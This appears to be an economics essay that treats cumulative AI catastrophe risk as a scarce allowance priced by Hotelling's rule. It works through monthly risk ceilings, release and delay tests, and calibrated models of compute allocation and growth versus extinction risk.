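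Regulators should treat survival as some evidence that an AI system is safe. Suppose assessors think a system is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a hazard of 0.02 a year. The probability that it is dangerous falls from 50 percent to 49.5 percent after one safe year, and to 45 percent after ten. Estimates of its future hazard should therefore fall from 0.010 a year to 0.009 after a decade, which is far too little to justify restoring the full risk allowance. The drop is small because, when the hazard is low, even a dangerous system will nearly always get through a year without causing a catastrophe.

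Hotelling's rule therefore needs a commitment that binds survivors. Without one, nobody has a reason to save risk for later.

### Can a society reasonably bind its survivors?

Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* reviews how economists model people who will later want to abandon their own plans. A standard example is somebody who wants to try an addictive drug and stop before it does harm, but will not want to stop once addicted. A myopic chooser starts the drug, expecting to stop, and becomes an addict. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and never starts. A resolute chooser starts and stops as planned, despite no longer wanting to.

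The same types of chooser appear in the two-period example with no damage component. Suppose next year's regulator will treat a safe year as grounds to restore the full ten units, and will then use them all. A myopic regulator uses 5.12 units this year as planned, so the total is 15.12 units, about 50% more than the allowance. A sophisticated regulator who wants to keep the total to ten must use nothing this year, which yields $47.6 trillion in present value. If this year's and next year's regulators are both resolute, the society gets the original $73.2 trillion. The ability to bind next year's regulator is therefore worth $25.6 trillion, about a third of the most the allowance can yield.

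That makes the commitment useful for the founders, but it doesn't show that the survivors would be wrong to break it. Under the standard theory of choice, they would be right to ignore past risk. The theory requires preferences to be separable, meaning that what happens in one possible state of the world doesn't affect how good an outcome is in another. A lifetime allowance violates this because it makes the risk that survivors may take depend on their earlier chance of not surviving.

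*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) asks whether breaking this requirement is irrational, using the Allais paradox. Many people would choose $1 million for certain over a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. The two choices look sensible, but no separable preferences can produce both.

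The second lottery can also be run in stages, with a hundred tickets. The first stage reveals whether the drawn ticket is one of the 89 that pay nothing. If it isn't, an imaginary player called Frieda chooses between $1 million for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. She takes the sure million, even though in advance she would have chosen the gamble. Like the survivors of a safe year, she has come through part of the risk and no longer wants what she planned. She would even pay beforehand to commit herself to the gamble. The economist Peter Hammond and others have taken this behavior as proof that preferences like Frieda's are irrational.

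The paper argues that the verdict depends on what Frieda ultimately cares about. If she cares about the gambles themselves, as they look at the moment of choice, she will change her mind, but doing so serves her own ends and is not irrational. If she cares only about the outcomes, changing her mind may well be a mistake, but she can avoid it by sticking to her plan, without giving up her preferences. Similarly, a society can keep to its original total risk allowance without being irrational, though it does not follow that it must.

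One can also deny that survivors start afresh. *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility* describes an argument by the economist Mark Machina that people's later preferences come from their earlier ones, adjusted for any risk they have already borne. If so, the later choice always matches the plan, and the risk the driver ran on Friday still counts against the allowance on Saturday. The argument is more convincing for a person than for a country. Somebody born in 2045 did not bear the risks of 2030 and may feel little obligation to count them. In the example without a substitute, half the allowance is gone after 14 years, so later generations would live under a tighter limit than the founders set for themselves. They would also be safer, and they would inherit any benefits the early risks produced.

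Whether the commitment is reasonable depends on why the society has a limit. If the allowance is only a rough way to weigh costs against benefits, the critic is right, and the regulator should charge each project the damage component and ignore past risk. But if the allowance is a promise to the people exposed at the start, or a guard against regulators who will always find one more risk worth taking, resetting it after each safe year defeats its purpose. A sensible rule would then let new evidence change the accounts, but would credit survival only for the little evidence it provides.

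Such a rule may not last, because a later legislature can repeal it. If people expect the risk allowance to be reset, they have less reason to save part of it for later, just as companies have less reason to save their allowance if they expect the government to cancel the unused part.

*Risk Contracts* expresses the hope that AI systems could be more reliable than legislatures, because their builders could design them never to give themselves a new budget. Under the post's sample rules, breaking a contract counts as destroying the world, so even a one in a billion chance that a successor will reset its budget would exceed a starting budget of 5 × 10^-12. The rule is strict enough, but no developer today could verify an AI system's future behavior with anything near that precision.

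### Monthly ceilings

The most specific current proposal takes the form of a risk ceiling, which is a limit that refills every month. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published four options for slowing down American AI companies. The simplest is a temporary pause. Another would reserve minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research. A third would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. The fourth, which the group considers the best if a government can carry it out well, is a ceiling on the existential risk each company creates.

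Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk over a specified future period. The government would average their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require the average to stay below the ceiling.

The group illustrates the ceiling with a takeoff period, which runs from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It supposes that this would take 18 months at full speed and carry a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. With the ceiling, the chance might fall to around 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. For three companies, the group puts the average risk at roughly 1 percent per company per month. These numbers are illustrative, and the group says it is highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would be and how hard it is to make AI safe.

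A 40 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51. Spread evenly over 18 months, that is 0.028 a month, or 0.0095 (just under 1 percent) a month for each of three companies. At full speed, the same calculation gives 2.6 percent per company per month.

The monthly ceiling of 1 percent per company works only for an 18-month takeoff, but a ceiling is supposed to slow development. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, which suggests that the takeoff could stretch to perhaps 30 months. A 40 percent total would then allow only 0.57 percent per company per month. Adding a fourth company would also raise the total, from 42 percent to 51 percent over 18 months at 1 percent per company per month.

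The group itself calls the threshold "enormously high" compared with aviation. One percent a month is about 14 in a million per hour, or about 14,000 times the American limit of one in a billion per flight-hour. The group defends the threshold by arguing that even 1 percent might be very hard to achieve while AI is changing so quickly.

### What a ceiling does to the price

Under a ceiling, each month has its own limit and therefore its own scarcity rent, m(t):

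B_h = V(t) + m(t).

As with the separate yearly caps in the two-period example, the regulator can't move risk between months, so the rent in one month doesn't constrain the rent in another. The rent is zero in any month when developers want less risk than the ceiling permits, and it can jump to any level when they want more.

Suppose that during the first 12 months of takeoff, the three companies want to take a combined hazard of only 0.01 a month, because their models are still fairly weak. In the last six months, they want to take as much as they can. An even ceiling of 0.028 a month would then bind only in those last six months. The cumulative hazard would be 0.29, which is a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, and 0.22 of the intended total would go unused. Someone who thinks a 40 percent chance is far too high would welcome that. But if 25 percent is the right total, an allowance that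 companies could carry forward would bring more benefit for the same total risk, because they could give up their least valuable early risks and take more valuable ones later.

To let the companies reach the full 0.51, the regulator would need a ceiling of 0.065 a month in the last six months, or 2.2 percent per company. If the same ceiling applied from the start, it would permit a total of 1.17, or a 69 percent chance of catastrophe, which is not far below the 75 percent at full speed. A flat ceiling high enough for the dangerous months therefore does little to limit the total. A total allowance would limit the probability directly, as Gan also points out.

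The AI Futures Project expects risk to be uneven in this way. Because the early stages of takeoff might carry less risk than the later ones, it would set the monthly maximum above the 1 percent average. It still cares most about slowing down late in takeoff, when going too fast is most dangerous and smarter AI systems could put the extra time to good use in alignment and governance. A fixed limit on computing power for research would add most of its extra time early, when capabilities are fairly low, whereas a risk ceiling has little effect while models are weak and forces companies to slow down once the hazard is high.

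Ceilings and totals also give companies different incentives to be safe. The group argues that a ceiling would encourage companies to agree on AI methods that are safer but ten times less efficient. A company near its ceiling would have that incentive, but one comfortably below it gains nothing by becoming safer, because it can't carry unused risk forward. If it could, it would have a reason to reduce risk every month and to pay for research that makes its later models safer. The group concedes that its scheme may not do enough to encourage long-run safety research. Letting companies carry risk forward would help, provided each company had its own share of the allowance and trusted the government to honor it.

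A ceiling has advantages over a total. If assessors badly underestimate a company's risk in one month, they can correct the estimate the next month without reopening years of accounts. A government can also adjust a ceiling as conditions change, and the AI Futures Project would loosen it if China sped up. Most importantly, a total on its own doesn't stop a company from saving its allowance for two years and then using all of it on a single training run.

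A regulator could combine the two by letting companies carry unused risk forward while capping how much they use in any one month. The price of risk would then be V(t) + λe^(rt + H(t)) + m(t), where m(t) is zero in months when companies stay below the cap. Hotelling's rule would hold across those months, and the price would rise above the path the rule predicts only in months when companies reached the cap.

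## Worked calculations: what the rule implies for early and late releases

Once a regulator has a price for risk, it can judge releases one at a time. It divides a release's benefits by the units of risk the release would use, and approves the release if the result is at least the current price.

In the earlier example without a safe substitute, a unit of risk (about 0.1 percentage points) costs $5 trillion at the start, and the price grows at 5 percent a year. Suppose a new model would bring $20 billion a year in benefits for ten years, worth $157 billion on the day of release, and would add 0.002 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. That is 0.02 units of risk, so the benefits are $7.9 trillion per unit. This exceeds the year 1 price of $5.3 trillion, so the rule allows the release, but an identical model would not qualify in year 15, when the price is $10.6 trillion.

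The later model is just as safe and useful, but only 4.7 of the original ten units remain, and other projects can make better use of them. The hurdle doubles every 14 years. A developer can meet the rising hurdle by increasing benefits per unit of risk by 5 percent a year, by making models more useful or safer.

A model uses some risk in training and more during its years of service, and the price of risk rises over that time. Because the price grows at exactly the discount rate, a unit of risk costs $5 trillion in present value whenever the model uses it. The regulator can therefore add up the units used over the model's life and multiply by $5 trillion, which here gives $100 billion.

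The regulator must also count expected damage only once. It can compare benefits before damage with the total price of risk, which already includes that damage, or benefits after damage with the scarcity rent alone. The examples below leave damage out unless stated otherwise.

Errors in the risk estimate matter far more than a few years of price growth. If assessors estimate only that the model will use between 0.01 and 0.04 units, its benefit per unit is between $3.9 trillion and $15.7 trillion. That factor of four affects the test as much as 28 years of price growth.

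### The delay test

Waiting does not by itself save any allowance or raise the present value of the bill. If a developer releases the same model a year later, the rising price increases the bill from $100 billion to $105 billion, but its present value is still $100 billion. Delay helps only if it lowers the risk or raises the benefits.

Suppose a year of safety work would cut the model's risk from 0.002 to 0.0012 percentage points. This would reduce the cost of that risk from $100 billion to $60 billion, saving $40 billion. The regulator has to weigh the saving against the benefits lost, which depend on whether the delay shortens the model's service life. If the model still gets its full ten years of service, all its benefits arrive a year late and lose $7.7 billion in present value. If a successor will replace it on a fixed date anyway, a year of benefits worth $19.5 billion is lost permanently.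 Both losses are smaller than the $40 billion saved, so the delay is worthwhile in either case.

The net gain from waiting eventually falls, so the developer should not wait indefinitely. If the replacement date is fixed and safety work removes 40 percent of the remaining risk each year, the net gain is about $20 billion after one year, $26 billion after two and $23 billion after three. The developer should wait as long as another month of safety work saves allowance worth more than the benefits lost that month. The best delay changes little with the speed of safety work, and is longest when that speed is moderate.

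| Share of remaining risk removed per year of waiting | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 15% | None |
| 25% | 18 months |
| 40% | 24 months |
| 60% | 21 months |
| 90% | 13 months |
| 99% | 8 months |

If safety work is slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the lost benefits, while very fast work removes most of the danger within months. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, finds the same pattern in a model with no risk allowance, where the downside of waiting is that people alive today go on dying of disease and old age. Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once developers have the finished system to study. In many of the paper's scenarios, the best plan is therefore to pause briefly at that point, often for months or a few years, before deploying it widely.

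The damage component adds a small reason to wait. If survival is worth $100 trillion a year, a catastrophe that comes a year later destroys $100 trillion less. For a model that uses 0.02 units of risk, this makes a year's delay worth an extra $2 billion.

### Dangers that continue during a delay

The test so far assumes that nothing else goes wrong while the developer waits. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, considers a superintelligent system that could protect humanity from other threats, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Waiting makes the system safer but leaves people exposed to those threats. It is best to deploy when the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a safe deployment has fallen to the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If deployment risk falls by 10 percent a year and the background risk is 0.1 percent a year, the best time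 to deploy is when deployment risk reaches about 1 percent.

A government that fears for its own survival may face a much higher background risk. If that risk is 1 percent a year, the government would deploy at a risk of about 9 percent under the same formula. Binder points out that publishing a safety technique can increase total danger if it makes a system just safe enough for a selfish actor to deploy but still too risky for humanity as a whole. A regulator that charged everyone the same price for risk would reduce this problem, provided it could make the selfish actor pay.

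In the delay test, protection against other threats counts as a benefit that waiting postpones, and it can be very large. If survival is worth $2,000 trillion, removing an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year is worth $2 trillion a year, a hundred times the yearly benefits of the model in the example. A developer could justify almost any release by claiming a benefit this large, so the regulator should demand at least as much evidence for the risk a system removes as for the risk it adds.

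AI systems already in service are another continuing danger. Postponing a whole development program can change how long they run, though postponing a single release need not. Gan gives an exact condition for a lab that pauses and then follows the same path it would have followed anyway. A month's pause reduces total risk if the hazard still ahead, multiplied by the fraction by which new safety knowledge lowers it, is greater than the hazard of running the current model for another month.

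For instance, suppose later releases would use eight units of risk, a month of research would lower that by 1 percent, and current models use 0.03 units a month. A one-month pause would save 0.08 units and use 0.03, for a net saving of 0.05 units, worth $250 billion before subtracting what customers lose. If the research achieves nothing, the pause wastes $150 billion of allowance. This condition is less reliable when computing power is growing quickly, because a lab that has paused resumes with more chips. It may then pass through the later stages faster and spend less time exposed at each.

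### Releases too large for the price

The price of risk is the value of one more small slice of the allowance, so it understates the cost of a release that would use a large part of it. Suppose a single system would use four of the ten units. At $5 trillion a unit, the price puts the cost at $20 trillion. The true cost is higher because those units would have gone to many smaller projects, and only the least valuable of them are worth as little as $5 trillion per unit. In the example without a substitute, the true cost is 50 × ln(10/6), or $25.5 trillion. A system that offered $22 trillion would therefore pass the simple release test and still leave the society worse off.

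If the regulator knows from the start that the system is coming, it sets aside four units and leaves the other six for the smaller projects, at a starting price of $8.33 trillion. The cost is $25.5 trillion in present value, whatever the release date. It rises to about $40 trillion if the regulator has reserved nothing and the system appears unexpectedly after 14 years, when about five units remain, because only one unit would be left for everything else. A society that thinks it may one day want to take a single large risk should therefore charge more for small risks now.

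### A rising price does not mean early risk

A rising price means that use falls over time if demand at any given price stays the same from year to year. Two textbook examples make this assumption, as does the earlier example without a substitute. *11.4 Resource Extraction*, a chapter of an economics textbook, works through a market in which use of the resource shrinks by the same proportion every year. *14.5 Appendix*, another textbook illustration, has oil rise from $10 to $991 a barrel over nearly half a century, until buyers take the last 9 million barrels. Without the assumption of constant demand, a rising price does not by itself imply that society should take most of its risk early.

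For AI, the benefits of taking risk may grow quickly. Let the marginal benefit of risk at date t be A(t)h^(−η), where A grows at rate g. The number η measures diminishing returns: if the society takes 1 percent more risk in a year, the value of the last unit falls by about η percent. Hotelling's rule requires

A(t)h^(−η) = λe^(rt).

The left side must grow at r. It grows at g minus η times the growth rate of h, so

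growth rate of h = (g − r)/η.

The best path takes more risk each year than the last if benefits grow faster than the discount rate, even though the price of risk is rising, and less if benefits grow more slowly.

Suppose benefits grow at 20 percent a year, the discount rate is 5 percent and η is 1. Benefits can't grow this fast forever, because it would then always be better to save the allowance a little longer. So assume the opportunity ends after ten years, when a free and perfectly safe substitute arrives. With the same allowance of ten units, and A starting at 2.5 as before, the society uses 0.43 units of risk a year at the beginning and 1.93 at the end. The price rises only from $5.8 trillion to $9.6 trillion.

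| Growth of benefits (g) | η | Units used per year, start and end | Price, start and end ($ trillion per unit) | Share of allowance used in the last five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1.27 and 0.77 | 1.97 and 3.24 | 44% |
| 5% | 1 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 2.50 and 4.12 | 50% |
| 20% | 1 | 0.43 and 1.93 | 5.80 and 9.57 | 68% |
| 20% | 2 | 0.67 and 1.42 | 5.55 and 9.14 | 59% |

The price rises by 65 percent in every row, while risk-taking falls, stays level or more than quadruples. Faster growth also nearly triples the starting price, from $1.97 trillion to $5.80 trillion. So a regulator that expects AI to become much more useful should be stricter today.

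Oil economists have studied the same effect in the debate over "peak oil", the date when world production starts its final decline. Smith (2010), in *On The Portents of Peak Oil (And Other Indicators of Resource Scarcity)*, simulates an ideal market with a 10 percent discount rate, an extraction cost of $20 and a substitute at $100. When demand grows at 0.5 percent a year, production is highest at the start. At 1.5 percent growth, it peaks after the market has used 36 percent of the oil, and at 2.75 percent it peaks at the end. The price rises throughout in each case. Holland (2008), in *Modeling Peak Oil*, likewise shows that an efficient market can reach peak production with any share of the deposit left, from all of it to none.

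Such modest growth is enough to delay the peak in Smith's model because extraction cost makes up most of the price at first. Only the rent grows at 10 percent, so the market price initially rises about 2.5 percent a year, which cuts demand by less than 1 percent. A constant damage component would have the same effect on AI risk. In general, the formula should use the growth rate of the total price instead of r. If most of that price is damage, risk-taking can grow even when benefits grow more slowly than the discount rate.

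No one knows how fast the benefits of taking AI risk will grow. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) notes that Anthropic's annualized revenue had been growing tenfold a year. That growth rate is far above any plausible discount rate, but revenue is a poor measure of A because much of it comes from selling existing capabilities to more customers, which may add little to the value of taking another unit of risk.

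Gan's model of how a lab divides its computing power gives a lower figure. At a fixed level of capability, the discounted value of the lab's services grows by about 5.5 percent a month because computing power doubles every six months. If the marginal benefit of risk grew at that rate and η were 1, the best path would increase risk-taking 2.7-fold over 18 months.

### Eighteen months or fifty years

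Over a short period, the rise in the price hardly affects the decision. The table shows how much it multiplies over different horizons.

| Years from now | At 2% | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.65 | 2.72 |
| 30 | 1.82 | 4.48 | 20.1 |
| 50 | 2.72 | 12.2 | 148 |

In the 18-month takeoff scenario, safety work that removed 10 percent of a model's risk would outweigh the whole price rise at a 5 percent discount rate. So timing within a takeoff depends almost entirely on how fast benefits grow, how dangerous each stage is and how much safety research achieves in the meantime. (The survival correction matters more if the allowance is large, but it does not make waiting cheaper in expected present value.)

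The discount rate also has little effect on the starting price over so short a period. If the society had to use its ten units within 18 months and benefits did not grow, the price would start only 6 percent lower at a discount rate of 10 percent than at 2 percent. With no deadline, it would start 80 percent lower.

The discount rate matters a great deal over decades. In the example without a substitute, a regulator with a 2 percent rate is stricter than one with a 10 percent rate for the first 20 years. After that, the 10 percent regulator has so little allowance left that it must charge more.

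The relevant horizon depends partly on diplomacy. If the United States slowed its companies alone, the takeoff might stretch to two and a half years, and at a 5 percent discount rate the price would rise 13 percent over that time. The AI Futures Project estimates that an international agreement could extend the horizon by years or even decades. The choice of discount rate therefore matters mainly if countries agree to slow down together.

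A higher discount rate can favor later release. In Bostrom's model, the main benefit of a successful launch is centuries of extra life, most of which lie far in the future. Discounting reduces the value of those years more than it reduces the weight of the danger of dying soon, so a 3 percent rate makes longer delays worthwhile. If life after a successful launch would also be much better from the first day, discounting can instead favor earlier release, because waiting postpones that improvement.

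### When the rent departs from the discount rate

A regulator can also use the rule to check a plan. Suppose the rent under a plan is $5 trillion per unit today and $10 trillion in ten years. It rises 6.9 percent a year, faster than the discount rate of 5 percent. The later unit is worth $6.07 trillion in present value, so the plan takes too much risk now, and moving one unit of risk from today to year ten would gain about $1 trillion. If the later rent were only $6 trillion, its present value would be $3.64 trillion, and the society would be saving too much of its risk allowance for later.

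Gollier (2021) applies this check to climate policy, where a carbon price that grows faster than the interest rate means countries are cutting emissions too little today. The official schedules and climate models in that study often have prices growing by 8 percent a year or more, about twice the rate Gollier recommends.

The check works on planned prices. Past prices are harder to interpret because they also include jumps caused by new evidence about old models, even if the regulator made the best decisions it could at the time. Smith argues that a departure from the expected growth rate signals a change in conditions, while growth at the expected rate provides no new information. Under a sound plan, the rent grows at the discount rate again from its new level after a jump.

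Some departures from the rule are efficient even when everyone foresees them. Gollier finds that expected carbon prices should grow somewhat faster than the risk-free interest rate, because permits tend to be worth most when the economy is booming and people need the money least. If AI risk allowance were worth most in futures where AI had made everyone rich, its expected rent should also grow faster than the risk-free rate.

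*On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule* (2009) explains that mineral rent rises more slowly than the interest rate, and may eventually fall, when digging leaves only deeper and costlier ore. The AI equivalent would be early releases that make later ones more dangerous, for example by helping reckless competitors catch up. Early releases could also teach researchers how to make later systems safer. This is an extra benefit of taking risk early, so the rent should start lower and rise faster than the discount rate. A regulator that ignored this benefit would see the fast rise and wrongly conclude that it was releasing systems too soon.

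## Calibrated models of AI development and the price they put on risk

The examples so far use invented prices. A few economists have modeled AI risk with numbers from forecasts, company accounts or the value that governments place on a life, and each model implies a price of risk. The economists were asking other questions, so it takes some work to tell whether an implied price measures the scarcity rent or the damage component.

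### Hotelling's rule in a model of computing power

Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* models one lab that divides its chips among research on stronger models, safety research and serving customers. A regulator minimizes cumulative hazard under a service budget, a cap on the total discounted value of the services customers lose. A risk allowance would instead cap cumulative hazard, and the regulator would preserve as much service as possible.

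The two problems have the same solutions. Suppose the best plan under a service budget leaves a cumulative hazard of 0.7. If another plan had the same hazard and cost customers less, the regulator could put the difference into safety research and get the hazard below 0.7, so the first plan would not be the best. The first plan is therefore also the cheapest way to hold the hazard to 0.7.

Gan's multiplier on the service budget, ν, is the extra hazard the regulator could remove if customers gave up one more unit of discounted services. It is the same at every date because one budget covers the whole period. Its inverse, 1/ν, is the present value of the services customers must give up to remove one more unit of hazard, and it corresponds to λ in the earlier derivation.

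Safety research complicates the swap test because it builds a stock of knowledge. In Gan's model, a small addition to that stock removes the same fraction of every later hazard. The appendix shows that its value at date t is therefore the whole hazard still ahead, Z(t). Suppose a sliver of computing power at date t could produce either k(t) units of safety knowledge or q(t) units of customer services. On the best plan, moving the sliver from one use to the other brings no gain, so

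k(t)Z(t) = νe^(−rt)q(t), and therefore q(t) / [k(t)Z(t)] = e^(rt)/ν.

The first equation is Gan's condition in simpler notation, and the second rearranges it. The left side of the second equation is the price of risk, measured as the services given up per unit of hazard removed. This price rises at the discount rate, as Hotelling's rule requires. It is all scarcity rent, because Gan's regulator puts no value on what a catastrophe would destroy.

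The date in the formula is when customers give up the services, which may be long before the danger arises. For example, research in month 2 can remove hazard in month 17. The formula also holds exactly only while the lab can move computing power freely between safety and customers. In the best schedule Gan found for customer-funded safety work, the safety share falls to its minimum of 5 percent in about month 15, after which the formula is no longer exact. At Gan's discount rate of 3 percent a year, the price rises by less than 4 percent in those 15 months.

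### What a tighter limit costs

Gan's main scenario uses the AI Futures Project's illustrative 18-month takeoff, which has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. At full speed, the lab puts 50 percent of its computing power into research on stronger models, 5 percent into safety and 45 percent into serving customers. The main service budget is 11.5 percent of the services customers would receive during takeoff, or about two months' worth. The same budget is only 0.37 percent of services over five years, because computing power keeps growing.

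With this budget, the lab can raise its safety share to a constant 14.8 percent, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to 58 percent. Doing the safety work early lowers it further. If the safety share is 25.8 percent for about the first 12 months and then returns to 5 percent, customers lose the same amount, but the risk falls to 52 percent. A twelve-stage schedule that starts with more than a third of computing power in safety lowers it to 51 percent. None of these plans delays the stronger models. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent, the twelve-stage schedule lowers it to 14 percent.

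Early work is better because the knowledge gained protects more of the takeoff, and because computing power is worth less to customers at the start, when there is less of it and the models are weaker. The discount rate hardly affects the schedule. At a fixed level of capability, it lowers the monthly growth in the value of customer services only from 5.8 to 5.5 percent.

Gan's results for larger service budgets show that removing a given amount of risk means losing more services as the limit on risk tightens. The table gives the services lost per 0.1 of cumulative hazard removed, and each figure is an average over the step from the row above. In the last two columns, the lab can also take computing power from research on stronger models.

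| Services given up (% of takeoff-period total) | Risk, customers pay | Price per 0.1 of hazard (percentage points of services) | Risk, research may also pay | Price per 0.1 of hazard (percentage points of services) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | – | 75% | – |
| 11.5 | 51% | 1.7 | 51% | 1.7 |
| 34.5 | 36% | 8.6 | 34% | 7.7 |
| 69.1 | 30% | 39 | 21% | 19 |

The first cuts in risk are cheap. When customers bear the whole cost, lowering the risk from 36 to 30 percent costs about 23 times as much per unit of hazard as lowering it from 75 to 51 percent.

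A second source of computing power, research, keeps the price down when the limit is tight, but slowing research also hurts customers because better models arrive later. It hurts them more if they could use the chips that research frees when takeoff ends, because the delay postpones that gain too. With the 11.5 percent budget and constant shares, Gan finds that taking computing power from customers does less harm than slowing research if customers would get more than 63.5 percent of it after takeoff, and more harm if they would get less. The table assumes they would get 95 percent. Even at that share, slowing research does less harm once the service budget passes about 30 percent, because customers have so little computing power left.

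Company accounts suggest that research should be slowed sooner. In the first half of 2026, at least 73 percent of Anthropic's spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. In Gan's model, slowing research is the cheaper choice whenever research takes more than 64 percent, however much computing power customers could use later. But the 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so research's share may be lower.

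The price also depends on how dangerous takeoff is. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, the same safety work removes about a fifth as much hazard, so the price per unit removed is nearly five times as high. A fixed risk allowance would reverse this result. A society that accepts a 51 percent risk would have to give up services if the full-speed risk were 75 percent, but at 25 percent the limit would not bind and the rent would be zero.

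### The last three months of takeoff

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses nearly the same scenario and shows why discounting matters so little. In Gan's model, the full-speed hazard rises from 0.0047 a month at the start of takeoff to 1.20 a month at the end. A month at the final hazard rate uses about 250 times as much risk as a month at the initial rate, while 18 months of discounting at 3 percent a year raises the price of each unit of risk by less than 5 percent. Three quarters of the total hazard comes after month 15.1.

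Much of this concentration comes from the assumed speed of progress. Computing power doubles every six months and AI increasingly speeds up AI research, so the lab covers the second half of the capability scale in the last three months. Even if each step up the scale were equally dangerous, half the hazard would fall in those three months.

The benefit of a pause therefore depends on when it happens. If the lab resumes the same path afterward and keeps its usual safety share, a pause near the start of takeoff removes hazard at a rate of 0.117 a month. From month 15.9 onward, a pause adds hazard because the current model is already dangerous and little of the takeoff remains to be made safer.

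Gan also designs a policy called "learn-then-replay", which must keep the combined hazard of all companies below 0.0492 a month and delay no level of capability by more than 12 months. In the strictest version, the lab spends the first year using all its computing power for safety research. By then it has four times as many chips, so it can repeat the original development path with 12.5 percent of its computing power instead of 50 percent. The rest goes to safety, and customers get nothing until takeoff ends in month 30. Over five years, customers receive 13 percent less service than they otherwise would have.

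The remaining risk depends on how productive safety research is. Gan's central estimate is that a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. At that productivity, the strict version leaves a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. At 69 percent of that productivity, the lowest at which the policy still meets both limits, it leaves an 8 percent chance. Below 57 percent, no policy can meet both limits, however high the price of risk, because even a lab that gave up all its customers could not do the necessary research in time.

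If the regulator can be sure that productivity is at least as high as the central estimate, a cheaper version is enough. The lab learns for 7.5 months and then gives customers 38.9 percent of its computing power. The cost falls to 4.1 percent of five-year services, and at the central estimate the risk is 8 percent. Going from this version to the strict one lowers the risk from 8 to 2 percent, at roughly 40 to 50 times the cost per unit of hazard of the first cut from 75 to 8 percent. (This overstates the rise in the price somewhat, because there may be cheaper ways to reach 2 percent.)

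### Judgments behind the scenario

Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. Gan chose 8.3 percent so that a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. That drop is itself a judgment based on the AI Futures Project's example. The allocation paper's result of 51 percent would fall to 43 percent if the pause lowered the risk to 30 percent, and rise to 58 percent if the pause lowered it only to 50 percent. A 36-month takeoff with the same full-speed risk would bring the result down to 25 percent, because safety research would have more time to reduce the hazard.

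How late the hazard comes matters less for this result. Gan varied the share of the hazard that comes in the second half of the capability scale from 50 to 90 percent, adjusting the productivity of safety research to match, and the result stayed at about 51 percent. How customers value services has a large effect on who should bear the burden. Gan assumes that four times as much service is worth twice as much. If the value of extra service falls off faster than that, research should bear the burden even with the smaller budget.

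The assumption that danger ends when takeoff ends is probably the most important one for a risk allowance, which covers all time. Gan tested a fixed rule with the 11.5 percent budget in a case where danger continued after takeoff, and the chance of catastrophe was 99 percent. A society using this model to set its allowance would therefore need good evidence that AI will be safe once it outperforms top experts.

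### Growth against the risk of extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) has no risk allowance. In its model, society weighs faster growth against the chance that everyone dies, so the price of risk consists entirely of the damage component, and the model determines the total risk.

In Jones's simplest example, AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction each year. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. Each percentage point of risk brings ten percentage points of growth, so AI is worth using until a year of life is worth ten times average yearly consumption.

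How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. The value of life then rises slowly, and consumption has to grow 55-fold before the ratio reaches ten. This takes 40 years, during which the cumulative hazard reaches 0.40, a 33 percent chance of extinction. Logarithmic utility has a coefficient of risk aversion of 1. Economists often assume a higher one, which makes extra consumption lose value faster. With a coefficient of 2, society should stop after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4 percent, and with a coefficient of 3, after 2.4 years, at 2 percent. If the hazard were 2 percent a year, society should not use AI at all in any of these cases.

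A legal limit below these totals would create a rent. With an allowance of 10 percent, the society with logarithmic utility would have to stop after 10.5 years, when a year of life would be worth 7.05 times consumption. The benefit per unit of risk would still be 10, so the rent would be 2.95, or about 30 percent of the price. The example can't show how fast that rent would grow, because Jones treats all the growth and risk as happening at once.

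In a second model, the risk comes once, when society adopts AI. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth taking in return for different benefits. Without AI, consumption grows 2 percent a year and people live 100 years on average.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
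| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For people with a coefficient of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth is worth only a small risk, because consumption can improve a life only up to a limit. Longer lives are worth a much larger risk, since both extinction and ordinary death take away years of life. Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk. In a version with infinite consumption and a coefficient of 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 percent if AI does nothing for health, and raises it from 30 to 91 percent if AI halves the death rate.

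These results vary so much that they give little guidance on how large an allowance should be. More evidence about AI could show whether it will extend lives, but not how much people should value additional wealth.

### A price for the damage

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) uses the value of about $10 million per life that American government agencies apply when they set safety policy. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than average yearly output per person ($85,000).

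Avoiding one unit of risk (0.1 percentage points) is therefore worth $10,000 per person, or $3.4 trillion for a population of about 340 million. This is an estimate of the damage component, because people would pay to avoid the danger even if no law limited the total risk.

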